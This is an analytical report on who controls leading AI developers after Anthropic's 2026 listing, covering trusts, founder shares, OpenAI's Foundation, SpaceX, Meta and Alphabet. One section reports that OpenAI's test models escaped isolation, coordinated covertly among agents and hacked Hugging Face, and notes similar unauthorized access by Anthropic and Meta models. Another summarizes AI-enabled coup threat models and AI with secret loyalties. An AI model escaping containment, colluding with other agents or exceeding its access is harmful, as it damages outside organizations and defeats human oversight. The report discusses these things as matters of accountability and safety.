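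*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Their Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the new owners would have votes, but the same 49.9% would be split among more people. Amazon and Google still have some power, since some of Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that control when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to pressure the company.

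The employees' Class E shares are the hardest to interpret. In September the company planned to use them to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Class E matters much more than "limited matters" suggests, because it could decide a dispute between the people who run Anthropic and the trust that is supposed to oversee them. Many of those employees also own stock, as OpenAI's did when they signed the letter that brought Sam Altman back.

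### Seven founders, then possibly two

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They vote the founder share by majority, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", isn't a member.

If most of the continuing founders can't agree, the founder share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal, the founder share's votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70%. A deadlock therefore lets ordinary shareholders decide, which gives the founders a strong reason to avoid one. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless one abstains, so the rule will matter more after one of them has left.

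The number of founders needed to control the founder share falls as founders leave the LLC. Four must agree when there are six, three when there are five or four, and two when there are three. Two people could then control a majority of the general vote at a company that investors valued at well over $1 trillion when it listed. The founder share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the LLC.

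The founders wouldn't need to own much of Anthropic either. The seven started with roughly equal stakes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of them and keep a say in the founder share. A founder who did so would have about 4.8 million shares left, worth about $400 million at the offering price of $83.

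By Lichtenberg's figures, the company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly one share in twenty. That implies a total of around 17 billion. On that rough count:

- The seven founders now own about 10% of the company.
- If all seven gave away 98%, they would own about 0.2%.
- Three remaining founders who had done the same would own less than 0.1%.

Snap's co-founders could have kept control with 1.4% each, and even those stakes look large by comparison. The giving by Anthropic's founders weakens their temptation to put profit ahead of safety, but it also means they would lose very little money if they ran the company badly. Anthropic is relying on their character and reputation, whereas a conventional controller would also have money at risk.

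### After the founder share

When the founder share ends, investors holding Class A shares could elect three directors and decide the other matters that go to a general vote, such as a merger. The trust would still elect the other four directors, a majority of the board, and its share has no expiry date.

A hostile buyer would need time to win even the three seats. Once the founder share has gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. If the three seats are in different groups, the buyer would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and would still hold only a minority of the board.

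Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. If so, the founders will lose control without investors gaining it, since most of the power will pass to a body that investors didn't choose. That fits the company's argument about the mission. But the trustees' quality will then matter most at some unknown date, perhaps decades away, when today's trustees will probably have left.

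Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust share. Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weak safeguard because those provisions give directors wide discretion.

### How the trust works

Under the trust's original design, as Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the trustees could at first elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company met fundraising milestones. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to four of seven seats. It is a purpose trust, so the trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of enriching named people.

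There are five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

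Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq allows her to because Anthropic is a controlled company. Advance notice isn't a veto, but it gives her an early chance to object to the people who will elect most of her board, and four trustees who want a good relationship with the company may listen.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. Popular AI, however, reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through the directors it chooses. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn about it in time and persuade those directors or replace them. The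 directors could then overrule the chief executive or dismiss him.

All of this depends on the trustees being informed. The 2023 charter entitled them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organization. An earlier version required five calendar days' notice of a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes. That is very little time to assess the sale of a frontier AI developer, and trustees with other full-time jobs might need most of it to arrange a meeting.

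The majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided a three-to-three split between the trust's directors and the others. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats now needs an additional approval. If the founders control that approval, the trust can fill only three seats freely.

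The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, and the trust did not have to file it. Anthropic has since disclosed more about how trustees are chosen. But a summary can leave out the clauses that matter most in a dispute, such as who may sue a trustee and who can change the agreement.

### Can investors still dissolve the trust?

Investors probably can't change Anthropic's trust on their own, at least while the founder share exists. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The press calls this investor removal power a kill switch.

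Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that shareholders needed 85% of the voting power to override the trust. Until November 2025, one of two routes required only 75%, not counting the trust's own share and non-voting preferred stock. loops found no clause in the last charter before the listing that let shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The power to override the trust was therefore presumably in the unpublished agreement, and the 85% threshold may have changed since the listing.

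A threshold that high gives small groups a veto. Suppose opponents of removal hold a fraction *f* of the votes that count, and the threshold is *T*. The remaining holders have 1 − *f* of the votes, so the proportion of them who must support removal is

*T* / (1 − *f*)

| Opponents' share of the votes | Support needed from everyone else, at 75% | Support needed from everyone else, at 85% |
|---|---|---|
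| 0% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 79% | 89% |
| 10% | 83% | 94% |
| 15% | 88% | 100% |
| 20% | 94% | Impossible |

If 10% of votes oppose removing the trust, an 85% threshold requires support from 94% of the rest. When the threshold applies to all votes in existence instead of votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. In that case, if a tenth of the remaining votes aren't cast, support can reach at most 81%, and removal fails.

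The founders may be able to block removal with their ordinary shares alone. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together hold about a third of the company, apparently all or nearly all in shares that can't vote. The founders' 10% therefore gives them roughly 15% of the Class A votes, right at the level needed to block removal. That block should shrink as they give shares away, unless the recipients vote with them.

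If the founder share counts toward the threshold, investors can't remove the trust without the founders, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. If the founders want to remove it, they supply 50.1 of the 85 percentage points needed. The other 34.9 must come from Class A, which requires 70% of all Class A votes, or about 65% of those the founders don't own. At a 75% threshold, the founders would need only half of the Class A votes.

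Counting the founders' shares would thus give founders, rather than investors, the power to remove trustees, though they would need investors' consent. That could endanger the trust, because investors and founders might both want to remove trustees who were delaying a profitable model, and the trustees are the only people outside the company who can replace the directors supervising the founders. Mowshowitz's reading, in which founders and employees can overrule the trust, would be worse, because the founders might not need the investors' consent.

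### Fried's case for a removal power

The law professor Jesse Fried thinks mission guardians stay moderate when they can be removed (Fortune, 2026). His research with Reiter on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI led him to worry about guardians who take a stand that hurts both investors and the mission. Guardians have a reason to avoid such a stand if they know that a very large majority can dismiss them.

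The threshold determines how far the trustees can go against shareholders' wishes. At 85%, they keep their jobs as long as the most patient investors, with 15% of the votes, will tolerate what they are doing, even if it annoys most shareholders and costs them money. At 51%, they would have to please the typical investor, and there would be little point in having a trust.

This is a clever compromise, and I expect it to work well against trustees who drift from the mission. It works less well when the trustees are right. If the directors they chose held back a dangerous model for a year, every shareholder would lose money, and most might not believe in the danger. Shareholders could then unite against an honest safety decision as readily as against a foolish political gesture, because the removal power includes no test to distinguish the two.

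The argument also depends on investors being able to carry out their threat. If the founder share counts toward the threshold, investors can't, so the trustees have little reason to fear them and more reason to fear the founders. That might moderate the trustees in a different way, by making them reluctant to oppose the people whose work they supervise.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to get involved in ordinary business. In 2023 it said it needed the trust for rare, extreme events in which public benefit and commercial success might conflict. It describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to the filing, the rules for what happens after the special shares are gone are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

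This explains the trust better than it explains the founder share. If independent trustees can protect the mission from investors by choosing most of the board, the founders don't need a majority of the general vote to do that. They do need it to stop shareholders from approving charter changes or a merger that a weak board had proposed, and to keep three seats for people who know the technology. Those are decent reasons, but a narrower share, with a veto over changes to the mission and a sale of the company, would cover most of them.

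Critics mostly doubt that either share would stop a release. Berkeley professor Stavros Gadinis argues that the mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, published on the day of the listing, linked the same worry to the third anniversary of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss Altman, and most of them were gone within the week.

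Mowshowitz complains that the trust's members make it look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In its prospectus, Anthropic promises trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four are strong on the last three, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's work running a drug company is useful experience of testing dangerous products under commercial pressure, but it doesn't teach someone to interpret an evaluation of an AI model.

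Defenders can reply that trustees don't need to be technical, because their main job is to pick directors and notice when those directors have stopped asking questions. Reuters' trustees weren't expected to write the news either. But Reuters' readers can see its journalism, while Anthropic's trustees have to judge a danger that may only be visible inside the company.

### What the share price shows

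Anthropic's registration statement gave investors more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that the company's structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors still bought the shares, which fell back to nearly $83 on November 20, the second day of trading, before closing at $88.91, about 7% above the offering price.

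The price can't show whether investors approved of the governance. Suppose they discounted the shares by 10% because they had no say. Shares with ordinary voting rights would then have sold for about $92, and buyers who thought Anthropic a bargain at $83 would still have bought. We can't measure any such discount, because there is no Anthropic with ordinary voting rights to compare the price with. Funds that refuse to buy companies with unequal votes also lower the price a little, but that effect can't be measured either.

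The Class N sale is weak evidence of what a Class A vote is worth. Seven companies paid the same $83 for shares without votes, which might mean that the vote is worth nothing, as would make sense when Class A can't win. But the two classes should cost about the same anyway, because a Class N holder can usually sell to an outsider who then gets the vote. Nearly half of the $26 billion also came from two companies that had already offered or promised money. Google's $10 billion reduced its earlier financing offer by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier promise to buy stock.

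The share price would be a better test of investors' views on the lock-in if founders began leaving the LLC. If investors dislike the lock-in, the shares should rise as its end gets closer. But a co-founder's departure would also be news about the company, so the price would reflect more than the change in voting control.

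## How is control held at OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet?

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, while at each of the other big American developers one party holds it. A nonprofit controls OpenAI. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet, Google's parent. None of these arrangements has an end date.

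| Company | Who holds control | Economic stake | Over which decisions | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | About 26% in October 2025, plus a right to more shares | Appointing every director, changing the mission, selling the company, and stopping a release on safety grounds | The Foundation's board giving up its special shares |
| SpaceX | Musk, with 84.4% of the votes | About 40%, or 48% with options and shares not yet earned | Every shareholder vote, the whole board, and whether Musk keeps his jobs | Musk giving up nearly all his high-vote shares |
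| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | About 13% | Every shareholder vote and the whole board | Zuckerberg selling more than about a third of his shares |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with about 52% of the votes between them | About 6% in ten-vote shares, plus non-voting shares | Every shareholder vote and the whole board, if they agree | A founder's death, a fairly small sale, or a disagreement |

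The SpaceX figures come from its June 2026 filing. The Meta and Alphabet figures are approximate and come from their 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings.

### OpenAI's promises to two states

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run its business and that its nonprofit become a charity with a minority stake. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted that it keep control. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

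The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, no longer manages the business directly. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list what OpenAI promised in exchange for the states not objecting. The main promises are:

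- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N shares.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
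- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

OpenAI's directors are not allowed to weigh profit against safety, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation can, so the rule's effect depends largely on which questions count as safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who criticized the restructuring, says OpenAI has not explained how it decides this. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group also regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying.

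The OpenAI Foundation's control has no expiry date, but its board may give up the Class N shares that provide it. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice, but the state's memorandum with OpenAI includes no veto, so the attorney general would probably have to go to court to stop the change. By contrast, Belgium's energy minister could veto a pipeline sale, and also had 21 days to oppose it. OpenAI and California can end the memorandum if both agree.

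Investors have some power over the company's board because shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, 90% of the other votes would have to support it. That threshold will fall if the Foundation sells shares to pay for its grants. At a 15% stake, it would be 78%. But the Foundation would still choose the replacements, and investors cannot remove the Foundation's own directors. For that reason, Fried and Reiter think the restructuring did little to reduce the danger that OpenAI's investors faced in November 2023.

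### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is only useful if the two boards can disagree. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The exception is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

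OpenAI promised to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named one. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but that is a modest remedy for such a basic conflict.

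The Foundation has hired people to give away money, but the group found no public evidence of any staff supporting the safety committee, whose members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

The Foundation's finances could also make it reluctant to hold back a profitable model, because it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The restructuring valued the company at $500 billion and the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, so the target is a valuation of roughly $5 trillion, or more if the company issues new shares.

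Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against that. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had held up others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing which models the committee delayed and for how long.

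### An accident before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole credentials and copied private code.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the hack.

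The safety committee is best known for its power to stop a release, but these models did damage before their release. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have stepped in if someone had told it. In September it was still unclear whether anyone had. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The company also paused some work on a later model, Astra, as it approached a critical level of hacking ability, and promised new safeguards.

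Not For Private Gain says the accident was foreseeable and lists the mission-only rule for directors as "potentially noncompliant". The suspicion is reasonable, though a company can make bad safety decisions without putting profit first. Only the attorneys general are well placed to find out which happened.

### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public offering in June 2026, but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

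By December 1, OpenAI's IPO was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, so safety may not be the only reason for the delay.

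As of September 2026, OpenAI had not amended its charter since the restructuring, and the Foundation still held its Class N shares. The promises to the states do not end the rights attached to those shares when the company lists. However, Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Disappointing demand from private investors makes that more likely. New attorneys general could also view the agreement differently from the predecessors who negotiated it.

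### SpaceX: only Musk can remove Musk

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with two layers of protection for Musk. The first is Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), its amended prospectus, put his voting power after the offering at 84.4%. This includes options he could soon exercise and 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote before he has earned them. Excluding both, he owned about 40% of the company. Fortune (2026) reported a similar estimate of 42% from investment officials who objected to the plan in May.

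The second layer of Musk's control comes from the Class B shares, whose holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B shares exist. On a nine-member board that is five seats. Others hold about 384 million Class B shares, so Musk needs only slightly more than that, just under 3% of the company, to control the class. He could sell the rest of his shares, lose his majority of the general vote and still choose most of the board.

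The board of an ordinary company can dismiss its chief executive at any time, as OpenAI's did in 2023. At SpaceX, removing Musk as chief executive, chairman or director requires a majority of the Class B votes, and Musk has 93.6% of them. The board could not dismiss him even if it unanimously thought he was endangering the public.

Musk can pass his high-vote shares to relatives, certain trusts and some nonprofits without losing the extra votes, so control could continue after his death. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter dated June 9, asked SpaceX for one vote per share or, failing that, for the extra votes to expire after seven years. SpaceX (2026) had confirmed its final share price by June 12.

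SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law lets it restrict what minority shareholders can do. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must have owned $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 16%, so nobody can meet that requirement without soliciting him. A shareholder needs 3% of the shares, or about 390 million, to sue on the company's behalf. The bylaws also prohibit jury trials, and they prohibit class actions unless the company agrees to them.

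In its filing, SpaceX defends its takeover protections as a way to get better terms from a buyer, an argument any company could make. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, once had a legal commitment to the public. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's, but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. In January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexualized pictures of real people. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected, and neither shareholders nor a guardian could have forced it to act sooner.

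### Meta: the shareholders who asked about children

Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and he is both chairman and chief executive. He could sell about a third of his shares before losing his voting majority. His control has no end date, and he would keep it if he resigned.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The company had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings, according to a Reuters article that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

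Those proposals could not pass without Zuckerberg's support, because the other shareholders together hold only 39% of the votes. If he opposes a proposal and it gets only 20% of the vote, about half of the other shareholders' votes therefore supported it.

If Meta pays the full $18 billion, Zuckerberg will bear about $2.3 billion of the cost through his 13% stake, and the shareholders he could outvote will bear about $15.7 billion. He would still lose a lot of money, so the case does not show that he was indifferent to the cost.

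Winning a vote might not have changed much, because shareholder proposals in America usually ask a board to act, often by publishing a report, and the board can ignore them. But the case complicates the argument for protecting safety from investors, since some investors were asking for more attention to safety and the founder had the votes to refuse. Harm to children was visible and lawsuits were likely, so the investors' motives may have been partly financial. Shareholders would probably be slower to worry about a danger from AI that has not yet hurt anyone.

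### Alphabet and DeepMind

Alphabet has ordinary shares with one vote each, founders' shares with ten and a third class with none. Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes, which together give them a slim majority. If they disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Because Alphabet can pay staff and buy companies with non-voting shares, it can grow without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

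Fortune (2026) notes that companies usually present such shares as a way to let founders focus on the long term. Alphabet's DeepMind shows what that means for people who have a safety mission but work for someone else. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board as part of the deal, and Google agreed but never said publicly who was on it.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google, which was paying for the research, ended the talks that year. Instead, a board mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini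 models.

Timing explains much of this failure. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but they owned nothing that Google needed their consent to use. Alphabet's other shareholders would also have had no say in whether to grant DeepMind independence, unless Page and Brin wanted them to.

Google's employees had more success for a while. In 2018 thousands of them protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that commitment in February 2025. Page and Brin could have replaced the board at any point, so both decisions needed at least their tolerance, though there is no sign that either of them made the decisions.

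### A mission or a founder's judgement

Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin have control because investors agreed to rely on their judgement. The OpenAI Foundation has it because of a stated purpose, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI is keeping to that purpose. Not For Private Gain went through OpenAI's promises one by one and assessed which ones the company had probably kept. Nobody could do that for SpaceX, because Musk has made no comparable promises to anyone with the power to enforce them.

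Relying on a founder's judgement has some advantages. Musk's 40% stake means that he bears a large part of any loss, and he could halt a dangerous model immediately without fear of dismissal. A founder who cared deeply about safety would be better placed to act on it than OpenAI's committee, which relies on the company for information. But the same power protects a founder who doesn't care about safety, and investors can't replace that founder with one who does.

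The known cases of restraint come mostly from the companies with a mission. OpenAI's committee delayed models. Anthropic says in its filing that it limited access to its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, and chose not to build image and video generators. None of these cases shows a guardian overruling managers who wanted to go ahead. Kolter met no resistance, and Anthropic attributes its decisions to the company, not to its trust. Managers who already care about safety might have made the same choices under any structure.

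Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. A trust controlled Anthropic, a founder controlled Meta and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, but all three companies failed at the basic task of keeping a model under test out of other organizations' systems.

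## When does protected control become unaccountable power?

Every kind of controller makes mistakes, so accountability matters. A controller is accountable to the extent that other people can see its decisions, challenge them in court, refuse to cooperate, or remove it. Lock-in prevents removal, so protected control becomes unaccountable power when the other three checks also fail.

These checks are necessary even with a mission. In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) points out that a nonprofit board and a mission trust both give discretion to people committed to the mission, but neither specifies how they should use it.

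| | See decisions | Challenge them in court | Refuse to cooperate | Remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Public filings and some internal records | Yes, within limits that have grown tighter | Sell their shares or decline to buy new ones | Not while the lock-in lasts |
| Employees | Their own part of the work | Rarely | Decline a task or resign | Not directly |
| Courts | Documents and testimony, once somebody sues | They decide the cases that others bring | Not applicable | Only in unusual cases |
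| Governments | Whatever a law or contract entitles them to | Yes, by suing or prosecuting | Stop buying | No ordinary power to do so |

Accountability first requires disclosure, because nobody can challenge a decision they don't know about. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last among major AI companies in Stanford's 2025 transparency index. Anthropic's trust agreement was still private in early October 2026. Murati's account of what Altman had told her about a safety review became public two and a half years after the board dismissed him, and only because Musk sued.

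### Suing a controller

Shareholders can sue a controller they cannot outvote. Delaware judges have long been suspicious of deals between a company and its controller, who is in effect both buyer and seller. Suppose a founder controls a developer but owns only 5% of it. If the founder sells the developer a private company worth $2 billion for $3 billion, the founder gains $1 billion, bears $50 million of the developer's loss, and ends up $950 million ahead.

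Until 2025, a Delaware court would defer to such a deal only if an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it, as they had The Trade Desk's extension. In March 2025, with several companies leaving Delaware or threatening to, the state changed its law. Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders.

The founder in the example could therefore skip the shareholder vote and rely on a committee of two directors. The founder may have nominated both, since the law says a nomination alone is not evidence of bias. Controllers also no longer have to pay damages for carelessness, though they still can for disloyalty or bad faith. The same law limits the records shareholders can demand before suing mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. That usually excludes emails, which can show what directors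 really thought.

In May 2025 Texas passed its own law, which lets a listed company set a minimum stake of up to 3% of its shares for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf, and SpaceX set it at 3%. In Delaware one share is normally enough, although suits over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests require a larger stake. Supporters of both laws say that boards need predictable rules and that lawyers file too many suits to earn fees.

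The new limits on lawsuits matter more for recovering money than for safety. A court could make the founder in the example repay the $1 billion, but a shareholder could not use that kind of suit to stop a dangerous release. However, lawsuits also make documents and testimony public, and the new limits make some suits harder to bring.

### Fewer people to persuade

Founders of AI companies often defend their control by pointing to the danger of the technology. Levine (2026), in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, quotes Musk as saying "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders might then oust him on the advice of ISS, the proxy adviser. Musk's worry assumes that he is the right owner, but a technology too dangerous for the wrong owner is also dangerous in the hands of an owner nobody can remove.

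The fullest account of that danger comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. Seizing power has always required many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do much of their work. The report identifies three risks:

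- An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help in seizing power.

Some invented numbers show why the size of the group matters. Suppose each participant in an illegal plan has a 2% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. With *n* participants, the chance that at least one exposes it is

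1 − 0.98^*n*

| People the plan needs | Chance that someone exposes it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% |

Real people don't decide independently. Leaders choose accomplices they trust, which lowers the chance of exposure, while one person's refusal can encourage others.

A chief executive with no shares could also misuse the company's models, but the board could dismiss that executive if it learned of the plan. SpaceX's board could not dismiss Musk, because he has voting control. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei if they acted together, so in this respect the trust is a check on the founders. But a board cannot act on a secret loyalty it doesn't know about, so Davidson and colleagues also want audits that look for secret loyalties.

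The argument holds only if AI abilities exceed those of the best human experts and a small group has them to itself. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. That would make it harder for one developer to dominate, but the post warns that it would also let smaller groups carry out disruptive attacks.

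Fear of a coup can also become a reason to seek control. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that leaders who believe in the risk may try to make sure someone on their own side wins. Founders who lock in control to keep AI away from worse people can be suspected of the same motive, even when they are sincere.

### When AI writes the code

Employees can refuse a task, tell outsiders about it, or leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which probably weakens all three.

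A manager who wanted to remove a safeguard used to need an engineer to write the change and, usually, another to review it. Now the manager can ask an AI system to do both, so fewer people learn about the order. A mass resignation would also put less pressure on a controller if AI could keep the products running and train the next model. The AI might refuse, but the people who run the company decide how to train it.

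Staff may still be a check on a developer's leaders, because writing code is only part of the work. People still have to decide what to train, run the data centers and deal with customers. If fewer people do these jobs, each may be harder to replace. AI agents can also leave detailed records of what they did, which might help an auditor with independent access to them. The clearest test of staff power came in 2023, before AI wrote most of the code, so the claim that this power has since weakened is a prediction.

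Staff power has never reliably favored safety, either. OpenAI's employees used it to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They acted in their personal capacities, and OpenAI had already announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

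Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, would give employees a more regular voice. His *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* proposes that boards turn their pay committees into workforce committees that hear employees' concerns. Employees are not always right, he writes, but they know a great deal about how technology affects customers. The committee would consist of directors, so it would still answer to whoever chooses them.

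### Who would hold the power instead

Defenders of lock-in can reply that ending it moves power to somebody else. If Anthropic's special shares disappeared, its ordinary shareholders would choose the board, and people who own no shares would have no more say than they do now. Strine argues that the interests of large investment institutions are poorly aligned with those of the people whose money they manage, because the institutions press companies for quick returns. Savers also suffer as citizens when a company harms the public, but their fund managers don't have to consider that harm.

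Governments answer to more people than developers do, but they also have armies. *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup. Moving control of a developer to a government would remove one of these threats but strengthen another.

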